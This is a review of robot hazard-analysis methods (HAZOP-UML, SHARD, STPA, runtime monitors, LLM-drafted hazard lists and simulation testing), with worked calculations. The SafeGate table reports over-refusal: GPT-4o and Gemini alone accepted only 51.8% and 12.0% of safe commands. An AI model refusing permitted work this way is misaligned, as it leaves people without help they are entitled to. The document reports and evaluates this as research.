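Analysts usually write a robot's hazard list while the robot is still being designed. Several teams have published accounts of doing this for a particular robot, and these give an idea of who does the work, how long it takes, and which hazards the analysts find or miss.

### HAZOP-UML, step by step

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where analysts apply its guide words to quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow. The choice of what to apply them to is less obvious for a robot that helps somebody out of a chair. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applies them to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that engineers often already use to specify systems. The main example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame for care homes, with a mobile base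 and a moving handlebar. It helps elderly people stand up, walk and sit down, and monitors their heartbeat and fatigue.

The analysis has five steps.

1. The analyst describes each use case, meaning one service that the robot provides, and lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Standing up has nine conditions. For example, the robot must be in front of the patient, and the patient must hold both handles throughout.
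2. The analyst draws sequence diagrams, which show every exchange between person and robot in order. An exchange can be a spoken command, a button press or a physical force, such as the pressure on the handles that starts the lift.
3. The analyst combines each condition with six guide words ("no", "other than", "as well as", "part of", "early" and "late"), which gives 9 × 6 = 54 possible deviations for standing up. A longer list of guide words covers the order, timing, recipient and content of each exchange.
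4. For each deviation that makes sense, the analyst fills in a table row with its effects, severity and possible causes, and recommends a remedy.
5. The analyst collects the rows into numbered lists of hazards and recommendations, along with a list of assumptions for experts to confirm.

One row from the MIRAS analysis looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The battery has enough charge to help the patient stand up and sit down again |
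| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the lift anyway |
| Effect on the task | The robot stops while the patient is standing up or walking |
| Effect in the real world | The patient loses balance or falls |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure, or a mistake in the specification |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption in advance, and rely on the lowest plausible estimate of the charge |
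| Hazard | HN6: the robot causes the patient to fall |

The next row applies "other than" to the same condition. The battery has enough charge, but the robot misjudges it and does not start. This confuses the patient but does no harm. Every row, hazard and recommendation has a number, so an engineer who later changes the battery can find the rows that depend on it.

### Three robots and three analysts

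Guiochet reports the results for MIRAS and two factory robots. In each project, one newly trained analyst did most of the work, a colleague reviewed it, and experts, including hospital doctors for MIRAS, checked the results. The table combines the counts for use cases and sequence diagrams.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mobile robot arm for factories | Walking frame | Mobile robot arm that moves boxes of parts |
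| Analyst | Engineer | Postdoctoral researcher | PhD student |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations interpreted | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, or about ten working days. The SAPHARI analyst therefore had less than two minutes per deviation on average and must have dismissed most of them almost at once. The analyst interpreted only 6 per cent of the deviations, compared with 45 per cent in PHRIENDS, although both robots were mobile arms working near people in factories. The difference may come from the diagrams or from the analysts' habits, but we can't tell which because each robot had only one analyst. The SAPHARI analyst also interpreted the fewest deviations but listed the most hazards, so the number of interpreted deviations is a poor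 measure of thoroughness.

For MIRAS, Guiochet compared the results with a preliminary hazard analysis, a broader review that a safety analyst and robotics experts had carried out in a workshop. They had recorded six of the 16 hazards on the final list. The ten they missed included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

A comparison like this can't reveal a hazard that nobody found, but the overlap between two searches can sometimes provide an estimate. Working through the MIRAS use cases turned up 14 hazards and working through the sequence diagrams turned up 13, with 11 in common. If the searches were independent, the sequence diagrams would have caught about 11/14 of all hazards, so the total would be

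13 ÷ (11/14) ≈ 16.5.

The two searches found 16 between them, which would suggest that they missed almost nothing if they had been independent. But they were part of the same study and relied on the same description of the robot's job. If that description leaves out a wet floor, both searches are likely to miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Guiochet acknowledges that the diagrams do not record conditions such as lighting, and leaves hazards such as electrocution to other methods.

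### Hazards outside the robot's task

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions between April and June 2011 in which a team at the University of the West of England analysed a robot waiter. The team divided the waiter's job into tasks, such as picking up a drink, and applied guide words from SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The guide words prompt analysts to consider whether a system could fail to provide a service, provide it when it shouldn't, provide it too early or too late, or get a value wrong.

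The sessions produced sensible results. The team noticed that a cup might spin in the robot's grip and spill, for instance, and recommended a gripper that would prevent this, perhaps one with four fingers. But the analysis was so slow that the team completed only part of it. The guide words also focused the analysis on faults inside the robot, while the team kept returning to its surroundings in discussion. If the robot crosses a room too fast, the severity of the result depends on whether it hits a chair or a child, but the analysis included only the outside objects already mentioned in the waiter's tasks.

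Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore distinguish mission tasks, which the robot needs for its job, from non-mission tasks, which it needs simply to exist safely in a place. They suspect that most of what an autonomous robot has to do is of the non-mission kind. Their environmental survey starts from the place instead of the job, and analysts look for three kinds of thing:

- features of the surroundings, such as types of floor, stairs, lighting and temperature
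- objects, which analysts sort by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and by whether they can move
- agents, meaning people, animals, other robots and automatic machines.

The categories are abstract so that every object fits into one, even if no one has thought of that object specifically. For example, a cable on the floor is a line, and spilt marbles are a surface. For each item, the analysts ask how the robot would normally deal with it, how that could go wrong, and what the consequences would be.

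Four people tried the survey on the robot waiter in a session of less than two hours. They noted that the robot could slip on liquid or broken glass and lose track of its position, or fall at a doorstep and hit somebody. The earlier design had assumed a flat floor without stairs, so the task-based analysis did not cover the doorstep. The published part of that analysis includes drinks spilling onto the floor, but not what happens when the robot drives through the spill.

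In the most extensive trial, a master's student analysed a robot that guides elderly residents around a care home. The student's list included pets, wheelchairs, full-height mirrors, recently cleaned floors and children playing with the robot. The student also considered that the robot might fail to detect a staircase, fall and hit the resident. For this, the student proposed measures including a gate at the top of the stairs, a floor-facing sensor and user training, and grouped them in ISO's order for reducing risk.

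These trials show that the survey prompts people to think about different things, but not how much it improves a hazard list. Nobody gave two similar teams the same robot and counted what each found, and the people who tried the survey already knew to look beyond the task. Dogramadzi and colleagues also criticise earlier published MIRAS results for leaving out everything unrelated to the robot's task. That criticism only partly fits Guiochet's later list, which includes collisions with people other than the patient but does not mention pets, floors or other machines.

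### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Some robots have to stay in contact with people, so the usual approach of keeping a distance or stopping on contact does not work. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a research prototype whose two arms hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't provide this support during the X-ray because of the radiation, so people with little upper-body strength may miss out on screening.

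The team worked with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with relevant personal experience to develop a diagram of the procedure, and consulted a charity for people with spinal injuries. The diagram has eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then applied the SHARD guide words to each action and decision.

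The same guide word can point to a serious hazard for one action and a minor one for another. The team rates a late stop as a high hazard, but a late start to the arm movement is only an annoyance. They also rate the hazard as high if the arms start to move before the patient is ready, and as low for an unnecessary stop.

The team then used STPA to examine human errors, separating the radiographer's from the patient's. A radiographer might take the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture is stable, and a patient might move before the arms have returned to a safe position. Seven further errors, including trusting the automation too much, could occur at any step.

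Stefanakos and colleagues revised all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. One of them originally required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command within a second. The revised version allows the robot to act only once all the safety conditions hold, and the one-second limit starts then. A new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

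Of the 27 final requirements, 13 reflect findings from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone, and seven from both. The paper concludes that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it because the team deliberately kept the technical faults that SHARD had covered out of the STPA, which partly explains the small overlap. This choice also affects the paper's main finding, that many hazards come from bad timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts, because half of the analysis covered only human actions. The team worked from a model of the procedure and has not yet tested the revised requirements with patients.

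### Warehouse robots and a runtime supervisor

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an STPA from Amazon Robotics. The setting is much more controlled than in the previous case: the robot carries stock between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, in a warehouse where people also work. The analysis covers three hazards and nine unsafe control actions, such as failing to stop for a person within braking distance, or setting off again while someone is still 0.8 metres away. Negri selects nine scenarios that could cause such actions and derives eight safety requirements.

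In several of the scenarios, nothing breaks. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as a worker steps into the blind spot. In another, the warehouse lighting changes, and the robot's perception accuracy drops from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without triggering an alarm. In a third, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At top speed, a robot would then travel 36 cm before it could react, instead of about 4 cm. An FMEA of one robot's parts could easily miss the overcrowding, because it arises only when many robots work together.

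In the original design, the robot's local safety logic can only trigger an emergency stop or let the robot continue. Negri proposes adding a runtime safety supervisor, a separate layer of software between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It would check for unfamiliar inputs, gradual loss of accuracy, slow responses and failing sensors, and could slow the robot down before a stop became necessary. It would also resend any safety command that the robot did not acknowledge within 10 milliseconds.

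The supervisor is still a proposal. Negri counts all eight requirements as satisfied, but so far only in the sense that the design has a component to address each one. Amazon has not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots or the six-month field test with 120. Passing the tests would still leave some risk, because one requirement is to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, so a robot could miss 1,000 of them.

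### From a hazard table to an enforceable rule

Analysts write hazard tables for people to read. Before software can enforce a row of the table, engineers have to choose something the robot can measure, a threshold that leaves enough time to act, and an action that reduces the danger. Guiochet reports that Machin and colleagues (2014) used HAZOP-UML as the first step in building independent safety monitors for autonomous robots. An independent monitor runs separately from the main control software, so a fault in that software does not necessarily disable the monitor.

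The table sketches how a row for the walking frame and a constraint for the warehouse robot could become rules of this kind.

| Part of the rule | Walking frame | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient falls because the robot runs out of power | The robot moves too fast near a worker |
| Observable condition | Estimated battery charge | Speed, and distance to the nearest person |
| Warning margin | Enough charge to reach a chair and sit down, plus an allowance for error | Enough distance to slow down in time |
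| Intervention | Refuse to start, or guide a standing patient to a chair | Slow down, then stop if necessary |

In an invented example, helping a patient stand up uses at most 2 per cent of the walking frame's battery, sitting down uses another 2 per cent, and the displayed charge can be 3 percentage points too high. By the condition in the hazard table, the robot could start a lift at a displayed charge of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 per cent. But the patient presumably wants to walk somewhere. If getting back to a chair can take 4 per cent, the robot has to head for one when the display falls to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 per cent. Standing up uses 2 per cent before the walk begins, so the robot should refuse to start a lift below 9 + 2 = 11 per cent. The original condition covers standing up and sitting down but omits the walk in between.

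For the warehouse robot, one of the constraints in the analysis is a maximum speed of 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. A monitor that waits until the person is 2 metres away will act too late. If the robot travels at speed *v*, has to slow to *u*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *a*, while the person walks towards it at speed *w*, it has to react at a distance of

*D* = 2 + *vt* + (*v*² − *u*²)/(2*a*) + *w*(*t* + (*v* − *u*)/*a*).

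With *v* = 2 and *u* = 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared and a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the distance is 2 + 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.9 = 3.85 metres. Even this margin fails if a worker steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres away, because the robot breaks the rule before it can slow down. A stricter rule would make the robot slow down wherever a person might be hidden.

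Interventions need a hazard analysis too. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but it could make the patient fall from the walking frame. One of the new requirements for MammoBot is that its arms go into a low-force, low-stiffness posture after a fault or interruption. This reduces the danger of crushing the patient, but a patient who can't hold herself up may need the arms to stay firm until help arrives.

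In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) tested a similar approach. They used a hazard analysis to build a "Safety Protection System", which prevents the robot's controller from carrying out unsafe operations. They also estimated risk, which the hazard-informed pipeline does not do. They used judgement to place each hazard in one of four classes according to its frequency and severity, and required a safety measure for hazards in the top two classes. They found that the probability of a hazard rapidly becomes harder to estimate as the robot's surroundings grow more complex.

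The researchers introduced faults into the sensors and controllers of a simulated robot that moved objects around, and the protection system consistently detected and handled them. This is good evidence that software can enforce rules from a hazard analysis, but much weaker evidence that the analysis was complete, because the researchers chose the faults themselves.

### Expertise, cost and changing designs

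None of the four case reports compares the analysts' list with accidents or near misses from the robot in use, so readers cannot tell how many hazards the analysts overlooked. Guiochet found that engineers could learn HAZOP-UML in a few days but still needed a high level of expertise to turn the rows into a good hazard list. An analyst has to decide, for example, whether a fall caused by the robot and a fall with another cause are one hazard or two. The number of hazards on a list therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them, which makes totals for different robots hard to compare.

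Knowledge of the setting also matters. When Dogramadzi and colleagues applied the environmental survey to a search-and-rescue robot, they struggled because nobody involved had enough experience of rescue work. The care-home robot was easier, since most people know what a home is like, but some of the student's entries still rested on assumptions that a specialist might have challenged. Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* that engineers traditionally rely on expertise and precedent to find hazards. There are few precedents for robots that work closely with people, and human behaviour is hard to model in advance.

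A hazard analysis that takes half a person-month is practical for a robot with one job. SAPHARI had 15 use cases and 2,520 deviations, or 168 per use case. At that rate, a household robot with 200 services would have 33,600 deviations, which would take 1,120 hours, or 28 working weeks, to consider at two minutes each. This estimate leaves out hazards that arise when two services interact, and differences between homes. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect analysis by hand to become too expensive as tasks and environments multiply. They argue that a truly dependable robot will have to identify new features of its surroundings and develop suitable safety functions while in use.

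A hazard list also applies only to the design that the analysts examined. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the design. Retraining a learned control policy can introduce such differences, since it may alter the robot's behaviour without changing anything in the design diagram.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Of these, 29 modelled only the system in operation, although the cause of a failure may lie in how developers collected the data or trained the model. All 31 papers produced safety requirements, but only four also produced test cases, which engineers would need to check whether a retrained robot still meets those requirements. One paper tried using ChatGPT for part of the analysis, which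 could reduce the work of repeating it whenever the robot changes, if the model's hazard lists are good enough.

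## Comparison studies: hazard lists written by people and by language models

At the pace of the SAPHARI study, an engineer would need 28 working weeks to consider every deviation for a household robot with 200 services. A language model can draft such an analysis in minutes, which would ease the shortage of expert time if the drafts were good enough.

Early results were mixed. In 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 analyse six consumer products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers, and asked product safety professionals to rate the results (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). The model did best at brainstorming possible failures, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19 to 37 per cent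 of the scenarios that models wrote were semantically valid. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which resemble the instructions and warnings that ISO ranks last.

### ARGOS: adding physical facts to the prompt

*ARGOS* tries to make the hazards a language model lists more specific by giving it physical facts about the people, objects and places in an instruction. It works in four steps.

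1. A parser splits the instruction into units. "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing" contains the units "child" and "delivery", among others.
2. Software looks up each unit in a rule base that experts wrote and attaches the physical attributes it finds. A child, for example, is 80 to 120 cm tall and can accelerate sideways at more than 2 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds.
3. A language model writes a hazard scenario from one, two or three of these risk factors. When it combines two, the prompt requires that the accident be impossible without either of them.
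4. The model turns the scenario into a safety requirement. For this it receives relevant passages from ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and the limits of the robot's sensors and motors. It also has to check whether the usual remedy would create a new danger.

In the soup case, the emergency stop, the usual remedy, causes the injury. A child darts in front of the robot, the robot stops suddenly, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot and might collide with someone.

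The requirement leaves the limit as a symbol, but it can be roughly estimated. Braking at a steady rate *a* raises the soup at the front of a bowl of radius *R* by *Ra*/*g*. If the bowl has a radius of 8 cm and the soup is 2 cm below the rim, the soup reaches the rim when the robot brakes at 9.81 × 2/8 ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared. Abrupt braking can make the soup rise about twice as far, so a safer limit is 1.2 metres per second squared. At that limit, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 42 cm to stop, compared with 10 cm if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

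The gentler stop therefore prevents the scald but makes a collision more likely. To stop within 10 cm without spilling, the robot must already have slowed to about 0.5 metres per second. An engineer following ISO's order of measures would probably first put a lid on the soup.

### How people and a model judge scored the scenarios

*ARGOS* expanded 48 short "seed" situations, written by its developers, into 365 hazard scenarios. The study compared the system with plain prompting and with step-by-step prompting, in which the model reasons through the robot's actions before writing a scenario. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored a random sample of 108 scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored them. The table gives the average scores for uncovering rare or hidden risks.

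| Method | Human score | Model judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 6.43 | 6.24 | −0.19 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 5.29 | 6.66 | +1.37 |
| *ARGOS* | 7.26 | 8.56 | +1.30 |

Human raters scored *ARGOS* above both plain and step-by-step prompting, but scores varied widely within each method. If the sample contained 36 scenarios per method, the standard error of the 0.83-point lead over plain prompting is about 0.57, so that lead could be due to chance. The lead of almost 2 points over step-by-step prompting is much less likely to be. Reviewers described some of the step-by-step output as "Correct Nonsense". For example, the output for a scenario about delivering hot water repeated the risk of slipping six times.

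The developers report that the model judge scored about 1.5 points too high overall. The error varied between methods, which distorted the comparison. The judge reversed the order of the two simpler methods and almost tripled the lead of *ARGOS* over plain prompting, from 0.83 to 2.32 points. A developer who relied on this judge alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

*ARGOS* also still needs experts. In a separate test, a model again scored the written requirements out of 10. Plain prompting averaged 7.38, adding only the text of the standard gave 7.28, adding only the physical attributes gave 7.85, and adding both gave 7.97. Most of the gain came from the physical attributes, which come from the expert-written rule base. Experts still have to think of each entry, but they write it only once and can reuse it for many instructions, which could save a lot of time.

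The prompts also forbid the model from introducing any object, event or condition that the seed does not mention, unless the task logically requires it. This keeps the scenarios relevant, but the hazard list will omit the family's cat if the seed does not mention it. *ARGOS* therefore finds new combinations of things that somebody has already noticed. Its experiments compare ways of prompting a model and include no hazard list written by engineers.

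### SAFARI: rating the risk

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with engineers in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 anonymised cases from hazard analyses by certified engineers for the car industry. The cases come from functional safety work, which deals with malfunctions in electronic systems, and all concern a car producing drive force unintentionally. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about household robots.

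Given the road, weather, speeds and traffic, each of nine models first had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, converts these three ratings into a risk class, from "no special measures" through A to D.

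The models were poor at the second task. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall, and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 for the risk class. A few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

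Step-by-step prompting made one serious error more common. Among cases that the engineers had placed in classes A to C, the share that models labelled "no special measures" rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

Models were also sometimes too cautious, often because they misjudged whether somebody could avoid the accident. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h and a vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers considered this fairly controllable and chose class B, but the model chose D. A driver who reacts within a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would normally stop in about 20 metres, which supports the engineers' rating. The same question arises with household robots, because a baby on a play mat can't step away from a moving arm as an adult can.

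Results were less consistent on the first task. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for the chain of events. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that models generally do well at describing hazardous events. The low scores may be partly due to the answer key. In one published example, the engineers' answer has the car driving downhill, though the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, and the model loses credit for leaving out details of the road.

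Wu and colleagues also used a model as judge, but gave it the engineers' answer for comparison. On 180 outputs, the rank correlation between its scores and those of certified engineers was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on the criterion. This is good evidence that it ranks answers much as engineers do, but the correlation would be the same if it scored every answer 1.5 points too high. This kind of judge also can't credit a model for a real hazard that the engineers missed.

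### SafeGate: a hazard analysis for every command

If owners keep inventing new tasks, engineers could have the robot analyse each command as it arrives instead of trying to list everything in advance. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues built a system, SafeGate, that does this (*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, 2026).

A language model first fills in a grid of 12 cells. It considers the command on its own, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving, and at each level it looks for four kinds of hazard:

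- physical hazards, such as burns
- psychological hazards, such as fear or loss of privacy
- operational hazards, where the task exceeds the robot's abilities
- consequential hazards, where the robot finishes safely but leaves a danger behind, such as an object that someone could trip over.

For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the first level should reveal the scald risk and the last that the daughter's age is missing. The prompt includes an instruction to flag such gaps instead of assuming they are harmless.

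Ordinary software then applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. If critical information is missing, it asks the user for it. If a hazard matches none of the researchers' templates, it asks the user to create a new one. Otherwise it accepts the command and compiles conditions that the robot must respect while carrying it out.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on a benchmark of 230 commands. They compared it with two language models that judged each command directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check commands against constraints.

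| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (using GPT-4o) | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate was much more useful than GPT-4o alone and accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on similar commands could still be as high as 3 per cent. It was weaker on ambiguous commands, where the correct response in the benchmark is to ask a person. SafeGate decided for itself on more than 70 per cent of these, while GPT-4o alone usually asked. An owner would find SafeGate less annoying, but it would sometimes guess when it should have asked for a missing detail, such as a daughter's age.

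The benchmark does not show how much the 12-cell grid contributes, because SafeGate also adds templates and fixed rules, and Obi and colleagues did not test these parts separately. SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused every task would have done equally well. The tests on a physical robot produced only qualitative results.

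SafeGate accepts any command that no rule blocks, so the fixed rules can't catch a hazard that the language model leaves out of the grid. When the model finds an unfamiliar hazard, the user has to write a template for it. The user may know the house well but has probably never written a safety condition. Later sections cover guard models that developers train on hazard data, which avoid some of this work.

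### The competence shadow

Many tools for engineers have the model propose hazards first but keep a person in charge. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes one such tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. The engineer approves a description of the system, the tool proposes hazards, and the engineer then removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list.

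*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this order can make an analysis worse, because a plausible but incomplete list narrows what the reviewer considers. The paper divides the effect into four mechanisms and assigns each a number for how much the engineer can still find missing hazards.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Assumed share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Looks mainly for hazards that fit the model's categories | 0.8 |
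| Attention | Spends most of the time checking what is already listed | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | Drops some hazards because the model did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Gets a shorter deadline because the draft was so quick | 0.6 |

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of all hazards and a model finds 65 per cent. If the engineer reviews the model's list, the expected share is

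0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68.

The engineer adds only 3 percentage points to the model's work, and the pair do much worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer writes a list first and then asks the model for additions, Siddique's formula gives

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90.

Here the engineer's list influences the model and reduces its ability by 30 per cent, and the engineer accepts 70 per cent of the model's valid suggestions.

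Siddique acknowledges that all these values are illustrative, and the conclusion is sensitive to one of them. The second calculation assumes that the engineer has as much time as before, although the paper's definition applies time pressure to this arrangement too. With the same factor of 0.6, the engineer's initial share falls to 51 per cent and the final result to about 67 per cent, slightly below the result when the model goes first. Putting the engineer first therefore helps only if managers don't use the model as a reason to cut the engineer's hours.

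Siddique also states that letting the model go first does no harm if the model alone finds at least 74 per cent of hazards, but the paper's formula puts that threshold at about 84 per cent. In a third arrangement, three engineers and a model work independently and find 88 per cent of hazards between them. By the same formula, the three engineers would find almost exactly as many without the model.

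The data come from other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation have found that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, which is close to the effect Siddique describes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured a related effect in medical experts assessing tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice made an expert abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), while good advice corrected a mistake in 29 others.

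Over-reliance on automated advice may be weaker among engineers doing their normal work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that did not find it were of that kind. But most such experiments test whether people accept a wrong answer, and noticing a missing hazard when reviewing a list is probably harder.

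The case for using a model as a second analyst doesn't depend on Siddique's numbers. If an engineer writes a list first and keeps every entry, the model's suggestions can only add to it, and they may include a hazard the engineer has never encountered. If only 19 to 37 per cent of the suggestions are valid, as in the HAZOP study, the engineer reads about three to five for each valid one, and some of the valid ones will already be on the list. That still seems worth the time when a missed hazard could injure someone.

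Using several models might add more to a hazard list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that makes a model consider every type of unsafe control action for each controller the model has identified. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But a longer list is not necessarily more complete, and the tool can't list unsafe control actions for a controller that the model never identified.

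### Measuring what a list leaves out

Researchers often score generated hazards by how plausible they are. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) generate accident scenarios from a NASA collection of incident reports. They test realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar real report in a held-out set. They also calculate a plausibility score based on how many combinations of the scenario's causes have previously occurred with the same outcome.

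These scores help weed out nonsense, but they are a poor measure of missed hazards. A model that wrote 100 versions of the same common accident could score very well. Plausibility is closer to precision. To measure completeness, or recall, researchers have to start from the real incidents and check whether each one appears on the list. If 95 of 100 generated scenarios are plausible but the list covers only 22 of 40 later incidents, its precision is about 95 per cent and its recall is 55 per cent.

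*RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) compared the hazards that a model predicted for consumer products with real product recalls in the United States. The predictions matched the recalls closely for many kinds of hazard but less well for others. An average plausibility score could easily hide this difference. Old recalls are an imperfect test, though, because the model's training data may have included information about them.

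A study of household robots could avoid that problem by using incidents that happen later. Researchers would give every team the same robot description and the same number of paid hours, and randomly assign each team to one of three arrangements:

- two engineers work separately and then combine their lists
- an engineer writes a list and then asks a model for additions
- an engineer reviews and extends a list that a model wrote.

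The first arrangement is needed because any second analyst, human or not, might help. The researchers would also have the model produce lists on its own. They would then seal all the lists and record incidents and near misses in homes that use the robot. Serious accidents may be too rare to occur during the study, so a separate group could set up hazards in a test flat.

Engineers who don't know where a list came from would decide whether it covered each incident. Software could help but shouldn't make the decision, since Tetteh and colleagues found that matching entries by shared words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. The main result would be the share of incidents that each list covered, with severe incidents weighted more heavily. The researchers would also count false entries, because a long enough list will cover almost anything.

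At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 15.7*σ*²/*Δ*² teams per arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of *Δ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation between teams. If *σ* is 12 percentage points, eight teams per arrangement could detect a loss as large as Siddique's 17 points. Detecting the 5-point gain from a second analyst would take about 90 teams per arrangement. Researchers could reduce that number by having each team analyse several robots under different arrangements, so that differences in skill between teams matter less.

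## Simulation experiments: searching for scenarios in which a robot fails

A hazard list contains only the hazards that engineers or language models came up with. A computer can search for others by trying many situations in a simulator and keeping those in which the robot does harm. Engineers decide what may vary, such as where objects stand or how fast a person walks. Software then simulates a scenario, scores how close it came to harm, and uses the score to choose the next one. The score has to be gradual because most scenarios end without an accident, and a yes-or-no score would not show which of them came close.

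The hazards a simulation reveals depend heavily on what engineers allow to vary. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated a robot arm that drills and welds near a person's hands, and added random faults to its joint sensors. When the fault was a constant error, the arm sometimes came within 20 cm of a hand. It never came that close in 100 trials with noisy signals, because the software usually couldn't plan a path until the noise stopped, so the arm waited.

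### Simulated workers who make mistakes

In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Karlsruhe researchers Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) applied guided search to factory workers who do something unexpected. They simulated a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless cart takes the finished parts away. The worker has four possible actions (walk to the other station, pick up a part, put it down, wait), and a normal cycle consists of six actions. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, but only 266 remain after removing impossible ones, such as those in which the worker puts down a part before picking it up. The worker can also walk at different speeds and put the part in different places.

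The search scores each moment of a simulation as follows, and keeps the highest score:

- 0 if the robot moves too slowly to be dangerous (a typical threshold is 250 millimetres per second)
- *e*⁻ᵈ if the robot moves faster and is *d* metres from the worker
- 1 + *F*/*F*ₘₐₓ if the fast-moving robot touches the worker, where *F* is the force of the collision and *F*ₘₐₓ is the limit for that part of the body.

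A fast robot half a metre away scores 0.61, and a collision at 70 per cent of the force limit scores 1.7, which is the threshold for an unsafe result in this test. The search first simulates sequences at normal speed, starting with those closest to the correct one. It then adjusts the worker's speed and the part's position in the highest-scoring sequences to raise their scores further.

With 500 simulations, this search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300, it had no advantage (16.9 compared with 17.2), probably because the first stage used 180 simulations, too few to try every sequence once, and left only 120 for the adjustments. However, the hazards it found with 300 simulations involved fewer worker errors, so they may be more likely to happen in practice.

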